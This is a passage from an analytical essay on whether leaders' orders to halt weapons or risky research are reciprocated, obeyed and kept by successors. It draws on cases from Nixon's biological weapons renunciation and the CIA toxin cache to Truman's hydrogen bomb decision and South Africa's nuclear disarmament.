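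Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles. He also promised to remove tactical weapons from ships and submarines, store them centrally with air defence missile warheads, and destroy some of each. On long-range forces, he took bombers and 503 missiles off alert and said the Soviet Union would keep 5,000 warheads instead of the 6,000 that START allowed.

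Some of Gorbachev's commitments required little sacrifice. An American assessment of 31 October, in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev’s Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991), noted that the Soviet Union had already deactivated some of the missiles he counted. Koch adds that it was due to retire the submarines he listed anyway, and could not have afforded 6,000 warheads. Even so, Gorbachev's response was faster and broader than American officials had expected, and his promises about tactical weapons were substantial. When he met Bush in Madrid on 29 October, he could hand over a list of steps already under way. According to the list, recorded in *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary* (Chernyaev, 1991), all heavy bombers were off alert and work on several new missiles had stopped.

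Both countries went further in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Bush ended production of the MX and limited the new B-2 bomber to 20 aircraft. Yeltsin replied the next day, promising to destroy a third of Russia's naval tactical warheads and half of those for air defence, where Gorbachev had said only "some". The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later. Koch gives the initiatives most of the credit for cuts on this scale.

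The two governments never put the tactical cuts into a treaty. They agreed to exchange progress reports, but the Russian ones became less informative and the exchange eventually stopped. "Central storage" turned out to mean that a different department of the defence ministry would control the warheads, which could still be near the forces that used them. Von Hippel (2026), in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, estimates that Moscow kept about 3,500 tactical warheads and still has about 1,500. The United States has about 100 nuclear bombs in Europe. Bush's speeches led to START II, a treaty on long-range missiles, but it never came into force.

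The exchange's greatest effect may have been to prevent new nuclear rivals from appearing. Koch suggests that the other republics were more willing to send tactical weapons back to Russia because Russia would destroy many of them and the United States was making cuts too. The National Security Archive estimates that without the initiatives, hundreds or even thousands of warheads would still have been in more than a dozen republics when the Soviet Union collapsed.

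### Why did the Soviet Union answer in eight days?

Reagan never joined Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing, but in 1991 Gorbachev responded to Bush's announced nuclear cuts with his own in just over a week. Bidgood and Revill suggest several conditions that make a rival more likely to reciprocate.

Trust is the most obvious difference. Reagan's officials hardly knew Gorbachev in 1985. By 1991, he and Bush had dealt with each other for six years, had just signed START, and had cooperated against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. But this trust did not extend far below the two leaders. Chernyaev reported that many senior Soviet politicians and officers doubted Bush's sincerity and needed persuading. The prospect of saving money may have helped, since a Soviet official estimated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Concentrated authority within the Soviet government did matter here,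 because a more sceptical committee might have answered slowly or not at all.

Bidgood and Revill also advise leaders to tell the rival privately before they tell the public. However, the length of the notice cannot explain the different results, since Reagan had a day's notice in 1985 and Gorbachev had only hours in 1991. The manner of the notice did differ. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in person, and Bush then telephoned to ask what he thought. This may have helped, but a telephone call seems very unlikely to have changed Reagan's mind about testing.

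The timing of the two sides' weapons programmes probably mattered more. The programmes had been out of step in 1985, but by 1991 both countries had largely finished their build-ups, so neither was asking the other to stop halfway. Bidgood and Revill say it remains unclear how far this influenced the 1991 initiatives.

Their last condition is that the step should require a sacrifice and be hard to reverse. Destroying more than 2,000 warheads is harder to undo than a halt to testing. This condition conflicts with Osgood's advice to begin with small, reversible steps. Bidgood counts Bush's initiatives as an example of GRIT, but Bush began with a very large step. Even so, it was not an especially great sacrifice, because the armed forces no longer wanted many of the weapons.

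Differences within the 1991 exchange suggest another explanation. Gorbachev's reply of 5 October included a new one-year halt to nuclear testing. The two leaders trusted each other as much on testing as on artillery shells, and their weapons programmes were at the same stage. Yet Bush had told Gorbachev the week before that the United States was "reluctant on testing", and he did not join the halt until Congress passed a law the following year. He also refused to withdraw the last American nuclear bombs from Europe or to bring British and French weapons into the exchange. The leaders mostly matched each other on weapons they already had reasons to give up. A unilateral initiative may therefore work best when the rival wants to stop but not alone.

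That is a guess from very little evidence. Bidgood and Revill are similarly cautious about the eight lessons they draw from their three cases. The 1985 and 1991 exchanges differed in nearly every respect they examine, so nobody can tell from these two cases which difference was decisive. In the third case, the Soviet military did not believe that Nixon had given up biological weapons, even though Moscow signed a treaty banning them.

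Later examples, some of them in an annex to the same study, are less encouraging. In 2019 Russia declared it would not be the first to deploy certain intermediate-range missiles. NATO rejected the offer, and Russia has since abandoned the policy. Dmitry Stefanovich, a contributor to the annex, thinks the policy slightly slowed the arms race in Europe while it lasted. Rabia Akhtar, writing about India and Pakistan, similarly sees unilateral steps as a way to gain time during a crisis, though they may never lead to an agreement.

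In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct tests in which a missile launched from the ground destroys a satellite. Such tests leave debris that endangers all spacecraft, including the testing country's own. Many governments made the same promise, but most had no such weapon. Of the three other countries that had carried out these tests, Russia and China voted against a United Nations resolution supporting the commitment, and India abstained.

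## Do such orders get obeyed, and do they last?

A leader who orders a halt relies on subordinates to carry it out and on successors to keep it in place. After Nixon decided to give up biological weapons and toxins, CIA officers secretly kept some of the poison he had ordered destroyed, but none of the nine presidents since Nixon has restarted the weapons programme.

### The poison in the CIA's storeroom

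Nixon ordered the destruction of toxin stocks in February 1970, but in May 1975 CIA staff found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a small vault in one of the agency's buildings. The Senate's Church Committee held hearings on the discovery, and its *Intelligence Activities* (1976) contains the testimony and many of the documents. The chairman, Frank Church, cited a CIA official when he said that this much toxin could kill at least 14,000 people if they swallowed it, and far more if someone used the equipment stored with it, which included dart guns.

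The CIA had paid for work on poisons at Fort Detrick since 1952. The Army unit that did the work also kept a stock for the agency, including 100 grams of anthrax and 50 grams of smallpox virus. William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, knew of only one operation for which the agency had supplied the shellfish toxin, the flight of the U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. The pilot, Gary Powers, carried some in a suicide device but did not use it.

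In mid-February 1970 Nathan Gordon, the CIA chemist in charge of the project, drafted a memorandum warning that the Army might destroy the CIA's stock along with its own. He proposed moving the CIA's stock to a private laboratory in Baltimore. His division chief, Sidney Gottlieb, decided against the move, so Gordon told Fort Detrick that the project was over and that the Army could do what it liked with the stock. By Gordon's account, an Army project officer then telephoned to ask whether the CIA wanted its shellfish toxin back before the Army listed it for destruction. Gordon consulted two colleagues and said yes. He expected 5 grams but received nearly 11, put the toxin in a freezer in the vault and told none of his superiors.

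Gordon kept the toxin mainly because it had taken years of costly work to produce and might be useful one day. According to an explanation printed in Time, the officers "simply couldn't bear to see the stuff destroyed". Nobody at the CIA researched it in the next five years.

Gordon denied that he had disobeyed an order. He considered the toxin a chemical, and he thought the White House announcements applied only to military programmes and weapons of war. Neither argument is convincing. Nixon's ban covered toxins however they were made, and Gordon had listed shellfish poison under "toxins" in his own draft memorandum. He also had a copy of the public statement, which ordered the destruction of all toxin stocks not needed for defensive research.

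### Why nobody checked

Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, and his deputy Thomas Karamessines testified that they had agreed to end the programme. Karamessines said he had told Gottlieb to send any remaining material back for destruction, and that Gottlieb later reported that he had done so. Gordon swore that he never received such an order. Investigators found no written order. Gottlieb did not testify at these hearings, and Time reported that he had warned the committee he might refuse to answer questions.

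Helms believed that all the CIA's biological weapons were at Fort Detrick, and he trusted colleagues he had known for years. When Church asked who had told him the toxins were gone, Helms replied that he had read about it in the newspapers.

Secrecy made compliance harder to check. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the Fort Detrick project. Helms did not recall telling Nixon or Kissinger about it, and he did not think the officials who reviewed biological weapons policy in 1969 would normally have heard of it. Nixon may therefore have renounced these weapons without knowing that the CIA had its own stock.

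The Defense Department carried out the same policy much more thoroughly. In December 1969, Laird assigned responsibility for each of Nixon's decisions, and in January his department ordered Fort Detrick's six laboratories to inventory all biological agents. It extended the order to toxins in February. Nixon approved a detailed destruction plan in December 1970, and in November 1972 the Army reported that it had destroyed the entire stockpile, at a cost of $15 million.

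Even this inventory, drawn up on 17 February 1970, omitted the CIA's toxin and listed only a little over 2 grams of shellfish toxin. Robert Andrews, a Defense Department lawyer, thought the CIA's toxin had probably left Fort Detrick on 16 February, although the labels on the cans had an inventory date of 18 February. The department also had no instructions for dealing with the samples Fort Detrick had already sent to more than 60 institutions, some of them abroad.

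An order to give up a weapon therefore has to define the weapon clearly, and the people who hold it have to see the definition. The national security memorandum defined the toxin ban clearly, but it was secret and Gordon never saw it. The order also needs an inventory of every agency's holdings, including secret ones. Somebody from outside the agency should then inspect them, because Gottlieb's superiors had only his word that the material was gone. A deadline would also have helped, since nobody seems to have set a date by which the CIA had to certify in writing that it had nothing left.

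Eleven grams had no military importance, and the Army did destroy its much larger stock. But investigators learned of the toxin only because Colby had told his staff to report any questionable past activity and an officer mentioned the Fort Detrick project. Nobody knows how many similar cases remain undiscovered, so the known ones are a poor guide to how often people disobey such orders.

### What four successors can do to a halt

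Suppose a leader orders a halt, and each of the next four leaders independently keeps it with probability 0.7. The chance that it survives all four is 0.7⁴, or 0.24. If each keeps it with probability 0.9, the chance is 0.66. The halt has an even chance of surviving all four if each keeps it with probability 0.84.

In practice, successors do not decide independently, because some belong to the same party as the leader who ordered the halt and others won office by opposing it. Khrushchev ended his own halt to nuclear testing, and Chirac ended the one Mitterrand had ordered.

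President Jimmy Carter's decision not to produce the B-1 bomber lasted little more than four years. He announced it on 30 June 1977. The aircraft was expensive, and he preferred to arm existing B-52 bombers with cruise missiles. Congress went along only after a fight over money it had already approved. Carter prevailed even though the Air Force wanted the bomber and its suppliers were spread across the country.

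Carter stopped production but let test flights of the prototypes continue, so his successor inherited a tested design. The manufacturer kept much of its expertise, and the Air Force still wanted the aircraft. Ronald Reagan criticised the cancellation when he ran against Carter in 1980, and in October 1981 he announced that the Air Force would buy 100 of an improved version.

### Pauses in gain-of-function research

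Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes a dangerous virus more contagious or more deadly, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at American government laboratories, the Obama administration paused new federal funding for such work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily, and soon let some of them continue.

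The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, lifted the pause in December 2017, under President Trump. The government had always meant the pause to last only until it had a procedure for judging risky proposals. Obama's science office published guidance for this procedure just before he left office, and the health department completed the procedure under Trump. The pause is therefore a weak example of a president overturning his predecessor's halt.

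On 5 May 2025, Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". He also ended American funding for such work in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and told the White House science office to replace the existing oversight policy within 120 days. A stricter policy from the previous administration was due to take effect the next day.

The order's definition was broad, and that summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. As with the toxins, officials and scientists disagreed about what a president's words covered, though this time officials interpreted them broadly. The science office missed its early September 2025 deadline for replacing the pause, so the pause continued. As of late 2026, the order has not yet been tested by a change of president. It applies only to federally funded work, so private laboratories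 can continue.

### The anti-satellite pledge

In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not destroy satellites in missile tests. This was a statement of policy, so a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress, or ignore it.

The pledge seems to have survived the change of president in 2025. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's 2026 study, Sarah Erickson treats such national commitments as a foundation for further cooperation. She suggests regular reports, exchanges of information and more United Nations resolutions to make the commitments seem permanent, but these measures would not stop a president who wanted to test.

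The United States gives up little by keeping its promise not to destroy satellites in missile tests. It can still test missiles without hitting a satellite, and it last destroyed one in 2008. Other countries can track the debris from a destroyed satellite, so breaking the promise would be obvious. A leader can therefore tell whether subordinates have obeyed without searching a laboratory.

### Trump's instruction to resume nuclear testing

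On 29 October 2025, Trump wrote on social media that he had instructed the "Department of War", his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States had not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium by law.

It was unclear what Trump meant by testing. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Energy Department is the agency that tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so all the time without exploding them. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests. Most thought he meant nuclear explosions, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The next day he told reporters that the country had halted testing many years ago and that it was appropriate to resume because others were testing. But *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (Arms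 Control Association, 2025) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright as saying on 2 November that the tests would be "non-critical explosions", meaning ones without a nuclear chain reaction.

Five months later, a senior State Department official said that the government was still considering how to carry out the instruction, and did not rule out full underground explosions (Republic World, *'Made No Decision...'*, 2026). On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced an underground experiment in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. So the moratorium on nuclear explosions appears to be holding in late 2026, although Trump has not withdrawn the instruction.

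The condition of the test site may have helped preserve the moratorium. Daryl Kimball estimated in the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) that resuming contained underground explosions would take at least 36 months. If preparations had begun the day Trump posted his message, the first test could not have come before late October 2028, less than three months before his term ends.

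There was also resistance in Congress. The American Institute of Physics reported that Dina Titus, a congresswoman from Nevada, had introduced a bill to prevent explosive tests.

The instruction has still had consequences, since a leader can weaken restraint between rivals without carrying out a test. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, Russia's leadership asked for options for resuming its own tests, having said in 2023 that it would resume only if the United States did so first. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), by a group of arms control experts, puts the risk of a return to explosive testing at its highest in decades.

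### Why the biological renunciation lasted

If each of Nixon's nine successors had had a 70% chance of keeping his renunciation of biological weapons, it would have had about a 4% chance of lasting this long. It probably lasted because restarting the programme became much harder after 1969, though luck may also explain it.

The Army destroyed its biological weapons in 1971 and 1972. Part of Pine Bluff, where it had produced them, became a federal centre for testing the safety of chemicals. Nixon turned much of Fort Detrick over to cancer research. Army scientists continued defensive work there, although the Nixon Foundation describes the change as the end of all research on biological weapons.

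Without weapons or a factory, a president who wanted to restart the programme would have needed years and a lot of money. Suppose each of four successors independently has a 0.3 probability of wanting to restart it. The chance that the halt survives all four is 0.24 if one president is enough to restart the programme, but 0.78 if restarting takes so long that two in a row must want it.

Nixon's policy also became international law. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. The policy still had political support after Nixon resigned in August 1974. The Senate consented to the treaty that December, and it came into force the following March.

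The Biological Weapons Convention allows a member to leave with three months' notice, and American presidents have left other treaties without asking the Senate. But in 1990 Congress passed a law that made it a crime to develop or possess biological weapons. To restart the American programme openly, a president would now have to leave the treaty and persuade Congress to change the law.

Weak demand for biological weapons probably helped too. The Joint Chiefs had given them up with little resistance, and no service pressed later presidents to bring them back. Chemical weapons had stronger supporters. The United States stopped producing them in 1969 but kept its stocks, and no treaty then banned production. The Army began making them again in 1987, under Reagan. The two kinds of weapon differed in military demand, surviving stocks and legal status, so nobody can say which difference mattered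 most.

### The cost of disarming first

Nixon gave up biological weapons before negotiators had agreed on the treaty. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, point out a drawback of this sequence. Having already disarmed, the United States had less reason to press for verification. It had nothing left to trade, so even a treaty that bound the Soviet Union only on paper looked like a gain.

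The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

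The United States probably could not have obtained inspections by keeping its biological weapons. Soviet leaders had resisted letting in many foreign inspectors to verify a nuclear test ban, and a biological weapons laboratory is much easier to hide than an underground explosion. Insisting on inspections might well have meant no treaty at all. But renouncing the weapons early reduced the pressure to find out whether the Soviets would accept inspections.

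### Starting restraint and keeping it

A leader can order a halt before opponents organise, as Nixon and Carter did. But making the halt last usually takes other people, such as officials who destroy the weapons and check each other's work, or legislators who make it illegal to start again.

Requiring a legislature's consent to end a halt can make the halt last longer, even if the legislature agrees with the president fairly often. Suppose each of a president's next four successors wants to end a halt with probability 0.3 but needs the consent of a legislature, which independently agrees half the time. Each then ends the halt with probability 0.15, and the chance that it survives all four is 0.52, more than double the chance if each could act alone.

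Nixon started early enough that much of this work happened while he was still president. By the end of his first term, the weapons were gone and American negotiators had signed the convention. A leader who announces a halt in the last months of a term leaves nearly all the work to a successor who may not want to do it.

These methods suit a renunciation better than a pause. A government that plans to resume work on a technology will want to keep the equipment and the people who know how to use it, as Carter did with the B-1, but keeping them also makes it easy for a successor to resume too soon. A pause can instead be based on a law that sets the conditions for resuming work. The 2014 gain-of-function pause had such a condition, but it was only executive policy, so either Obama or Trump could have dropped it.

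## Do leaders with few checks restrain technology more often?

President Harry Truman had much the same authority over weapons as Nixon did, and in January 1950 he used it to order work on the hydrogen bomb. Estimating how often leaders restrain technology requires counting decisions like this one as well as the halts they ordered.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki split heavy atoms, a process called fission. A hydrogen bomb, which American officials in 1949 called the "Super", uses a fission bomb to heat hydrogen until its atoms fuse. Designers can make it more powerful by adding fuel. Government scientists expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody yet knew how to build one.

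On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded its first fission bomb. Less than two weeks later Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an effort on the scale of the wartime bomb project. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were soon lobbying for the same thing, along with Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

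At Strauss's request, the commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of leading scientists who usually had the last word on technical questions. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October. Oppenheimer (1949), their chairman, reported in *General Advisory Committee’s Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* that none of them would endorse a high-priority programme, although they thought an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

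The eight disagreed about what to do instead. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building the bomb, which they thought could become "a weapon of genocide". One of the six was Lee DuBridge, who twenty years later advised Nixon to give up biological weapons. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the bomb. They believed existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

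In the same report, the scientists called for more work on battlefield nuclear weapons and urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material. They also argued that the United States already had enough fission bombs to retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack.

The commission normally decided which weapons to develop after consulting the Defense Department. This time its members thought the implications so great that the president should decide. On 9 November its chairman, Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum reporting that they were split three to two (Lilienthal, 1949, *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission to President Truman*). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the bomb at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about controlling such weapons and, if that failed, to develop the bomb, provided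 the Defense Department agreed.

Smyth pointed out that the government could reverse a decision to hold back more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Dean replied, in effect, that a public renunciation might give the Soviet Union a monopoly, and that it made little sense to renounce a weapon before anyone had studied its military value.

The hydrogen bomb's supporters worked harder than its opponents to persuade the president. McMahon sent Truman a letter of about 5,000 words, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*. He calculated that the United States would need about 143 fission bombs to match one hydrogen bomb that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He estimated that development would cost 200 to 300 million dollars, less than a sixth of what the wartime project had cost. He also thought the bomb's opponents contradicted themselves, because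 they called it uniquely terrible but said it would add little to American strength.

On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. They wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, but did not ask for a crash programme. Two days later, in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) urged giving it the highest priority.

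### Seven minutes in the White House

Truman asked three people to advise him: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. The three met only twice, because Johnson and Lilienthal disagreed so strongly that Acheson preferred to talk to each separately. Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' paper straight to Truman, and by 19 January the president had told Acheson that the paper made good sense.

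Acheson took longer to decide. R. Gordon Arneson, his adviser on atomic energy, recalled in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1989) that Acheson had listened at length to three opponents, Oppenheimer, Lilienthal and the chemist James Conant. They did not persuade him. Arneson and the department's other main advisers already agreed that there was no real choice.

The three men took their recommendation to Truman on 31 January. McGeorge Bundy, later Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed the seven-minute meeting in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when everyone nodded, he said that the United States had no choice. He cut short Lilienthal's objections and did not read the supporting analysis.

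That day Truman wrote to Lilienthal to order a study of whether the weapon was feasible. The commission and the Defense Department would jointly set the study's scale. In public, Truman said only that the commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. American scientists set off the first large thermonuclear explosion on 1 November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device less than a year later.

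Most of the powerful people around Truman wanted the hydrogen bomb, just as most of those around Nixon wanted to give up biological weapons, so Truman's decision was not simply a case of a president overruling cautious experts. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes him as complaining of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", but adds that he seems to have had little real doubt about the outcome.

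### Would a wider debate have stopped the bomb?

The result depended heavily on which group had the decision.

| Group | Position on the hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | All eight members present opposed a crash programme |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Opposed development, three to two |
| Truman's committee of three | Recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal was reluctant |
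| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Wanted a determined effort, but not a crash programme |
| Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Its chairman wanted a crash programme, and members who had visited the laboratories were enthusiastic |

If the commissioners had decided by vote, as they usually did, they would have declined to develop the bomb. In that narrow sense, a committee would have shown more restraint than the president. But their decision might not have lasted. They told Truman that McMahon's committee was likely to act within weeks, and Truman could have overruled the commissioners anyway.

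A larger debate would have brought in more supporters of the bomb. McMahon wanted to take the issue to the public, and he hinted to the White House that Congress might react badly to a refusal. Lilienthal and the commission's majority also wanted a public discussion, but one that Truman would begin by announcing that he had decided against the weapon. Neither side could be sure of winning, but it is hard to believe that Congress would have chosen restraint five months after the first Soviet atomic test.

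More deliberation could still have helped by giving Truman another option. Bundy argues that Truman never heard the best alternative, an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs. Both countries could have continued theoretical work, and each could have detected large tests from outside the other's territory. McMahon had doubts about detection. He accepted that instruments would probably register the blast, but had heard that they could not pick up traces of the fuel. Bundy admits that Stalin might have refused, and that the agreement would have been possible only before the first successful test.

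People on both sides of the argument had suggested some approach to Moscow. Fermi and Rabi wanted a joint pledge, Smyth wanted new negotiations, and Strauss and Dean wanted secret talks before development began. Even McMahon proposed that Truman speak to the United Nations about international control. Truman tried none of these before he decided. The scientists kept their advice secret, as Truman wished, and nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea further.

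Waiting a few months would probably have done little harm. In *The Advisors*, the physicist Herbert York compared the two countries' later tests and concluded that the United States could have caught up even if it had begun only after the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion. In his article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged that the Oppenheimer committee had been basically correct. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks any president who held back would have suffered very heavy political damage if the Soviet Union had then seemed to make a breakthrough.

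Truman's authority let him end the discussion before anyone had worked out a compromise. The case suggests that a leader who decides quickly and in secret can miss a compromise that a slower process might have found, but it does not show that a wider vote would have stopped the bomb.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A much smaller and more closed group made the Soviet Union's decisions about biological weapons, and it chose to expand the program. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told a congressional hearing that the Communist Party's Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, while Soviet diplomats were completing the Biological Weapons Convention with the Americans. The two sides removed on-site verification provisions and a ban on research from the original British draft.

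The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the expanded programme as the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. In 1974 the government created Biopreparat, an organisation that made civilian pharmaceuticals as a cover for weapons work. In *Biohazard*, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, Alibek, counted more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health took part, as did the Academy of Sciences and the KGB.

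Workers at forty sites, across many organisations, could carry out the policy without having a say in it. According to Raymond Zilinskas, an American weapons expert writing for CSWMD, a research centre at the US National Defense University, members of the Politburo, the Central Committee and the military's General Staff made the important decisions. Even managers at Biopreparat did not have clearance to know how those decisions were made.

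The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had access to Brezhnev and seems to have helped start the expansion. He reportedly convinced Brezhnev that the country needed biological weapons that used new genetic engineering techniques. Velikhov later used the same kind of access to get American seismologists into Kazakhstan. Evangelista's argument that outsiders can change a centralised state by persuading a few people at the top therefore applies just as well to advisers who want a weapon.

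American intelligence agencies also gave Soviet officials reason to doubt Nixon's renunciation by passing Moscow false information that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The Soviet leadership intensified its own work in January 1973, at about the time it received this information. The false information cannot explain the whole expansion, and the Soviet military might have distrusted Nixon without it. But a leader who wants a rival to believe that a programme has stopped needs to control the intelligence services as well as the laboratories.

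The writer Ed Regis has called Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons one of the grandest failures in recent political history, because the Soviet Union and others continued their programmes. Jonathan Tucker, in a review in Issues in Science and Technology, calls that judgement too harsh and thinks that many more countries would have sought the weapons if the United States had kept its own. The size of that benefit is uncertain because nobody can count programmes that never began, but the renunciation plainly did not restrain the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most.

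Brezhnev's government was a closed group rather than a one-man dictatorship, so the case is a poor test of what a single ruler would do. It is better evidence about secrecy. American newspapers reported the dispute over toxins within weeks of Nixon's announcement, but no Soviet newspaper could have reported that the government was violating a treaty it had just signed.

### Gorbachev kept one programme and halted another

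Gorbachev inherited the biological programme in 1985, and it continued throughout his halt to nuclear testing. Alibek, a defector, recalls that Gorbachev approved an ambitious five-year plan for it, but this is only one person's account. Historians do not know how much Gorbachev understood about the programme in his first years. He certainly knew a good deal by 15 May 1990, when Lev Zaikov, the party secretary responsible for the defence industry, sent him a memorandum about it, which the National Security Archive has published in translation.

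Zaikov was responding to the defection of Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, to Britain in October 1989, and to protests the British and American ambassadors had made the day before he wrote. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports that Soviet leaders debated how to keep hiding the program and rejected the protests. Some of the work continued after the Soviet Union dissolved.

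One plausible explanation for Gorbachev's different choices is that he decided stopping the biological programme was not worth it. His nuclear moratorium won him praise abroad, but publicly halting the biological work would have required him to admit that his country had broken a treaty for more than a decade. A secret halt would have avoided the admission but won him no public credit.

Alternatively, he may have wanted to stop the programme but found the military and the weapons industry too strong or too secretive. That would weaken the claim that concentrated authority is sufficient for restraint, because a leader who could halt nuclear tests could not stop a programme he supposedly controlled. If he did not want to stop it, the case does not contradict the claim, but his authority still did not lead to restraint.

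### South Africa gives up its bombs

F. W. de Klerk of South Africa is the best example of a leader who used concentrated authority to give up a weapon. The country's white minority government had secretly built six nuclear bombs and begun a seventh. De Klerk became president in 1989 and soon asked a small group of senior officials from the atomic energy corporation, the state arms company and the armed forces to plan how to end the programme. In February 1990 he ordered them in writing to dismantle the bombs.

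Technicians took the weapons apart over the next year and a half, and a retired physics professor, Wynand Mouton, checked their work for the president. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk first told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993, and said that only ministers who needed to know had been informed of the programme. Officials had destroyed many of the records by then, but international inspectors examined the facilities and the remaining records and found nothing to contradict his account.

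De Klerk's government had less need of the bombs than its predecessors did. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, neighbouring Namibia was becoming independent, and the Cold War was ending. The weapons also made it harder to end South Africa's isolation. De Klerk had learned of them around 1980 as minister for mineral and energy affairs, and later said he had never seen much use for them in what was essentially a bush war. Some observers suspect that he also did not want to leave them to a government led by the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win a free election.

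Secrecy probably made it easier for de Klerk to give up South Africa's nuclear weapons. The Conservative Party, the official opposition in the white chamber of parliament, was fighting his plan to negotiate with the ANC. An open debate in 1990 would have let it accuse him of disarming the country while he negotiated. Officials who had spent their careers on the bombs could not appeal to the public either, because the public did not know the bombs existed.

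However, there is little sign that the military strongly resisted de Klerk. The armed forces had never found much practical use for the nuclear weapons, and the government mainly planned to reveal them in a crisis so that Western powers would intervene. Secrecy to avoid opposition in parliament may have mattered more than his personal power over the generals.

The same secrecy had allowed Prime Minister John Vorster and his successor, P. W. Botha, to build the bombs. Parliament could not question the programme in the 1970s or defend it in 1990. South Africa had six bombs to give up only because earlier leaders with similar freedom had decided to acquire them.

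South Africa has stayed disarmed under very different leaders. Nelson Mandela's government kept the commitment after 1994 and helped win the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. The ANC had opposed the white government's nuclear ambitions, so South Africa might have disarmed a few years later even if de Klerk had done nothing. But his order removed the risk that someone else would control the bombs during a dangerous transition.

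### Counting regimes instead of stories

Political scientists have compared all countries over several decades to look for patterns beyond individual cases. Most of this work concerns nuclear weapons, because researchers can identify those programmes more easily than biological ones. It also mostly measures whether a government started a programme, which is not quite the same as whether it would have stopped one.

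Early studies found no strong connection between democracy and the pursuit of nuclear weapons. In *Making It Personal* (2014), Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks argued that those studies had grouped very different dictatorships together. They built on Geddes's classification and separated personalist regimes, in which one person controls policy and appointments, from dictatorships in which a party or the army can restrain the leader.

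Way and Weeks expected personalist rulers to want nuclear weapons more than other leaders do, and to face fewer obstacles in pursuing them. Such rulers often end up in prison, in exile or dead if they lose power, so a weapon that deters foreign intervention is especially valuable to them. They also tend to keep their armies weak for fear of a coup, and a bomb can partly make up for that. Nobody in government can safely tell them the project is a bad idea. Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya both fit this description.

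The study followed countries year by year and estimated how likely each was to begin pursuing nuclear weapons, allowing for differences such as wealth and security threats. Personalist regimes were substantially more likely to do so than other governments. The result held when Way and Weeks changed the start dates of programmes and the statistical model. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that leaders with few checks are more restrained, at least in deciding whether to begin a programme.

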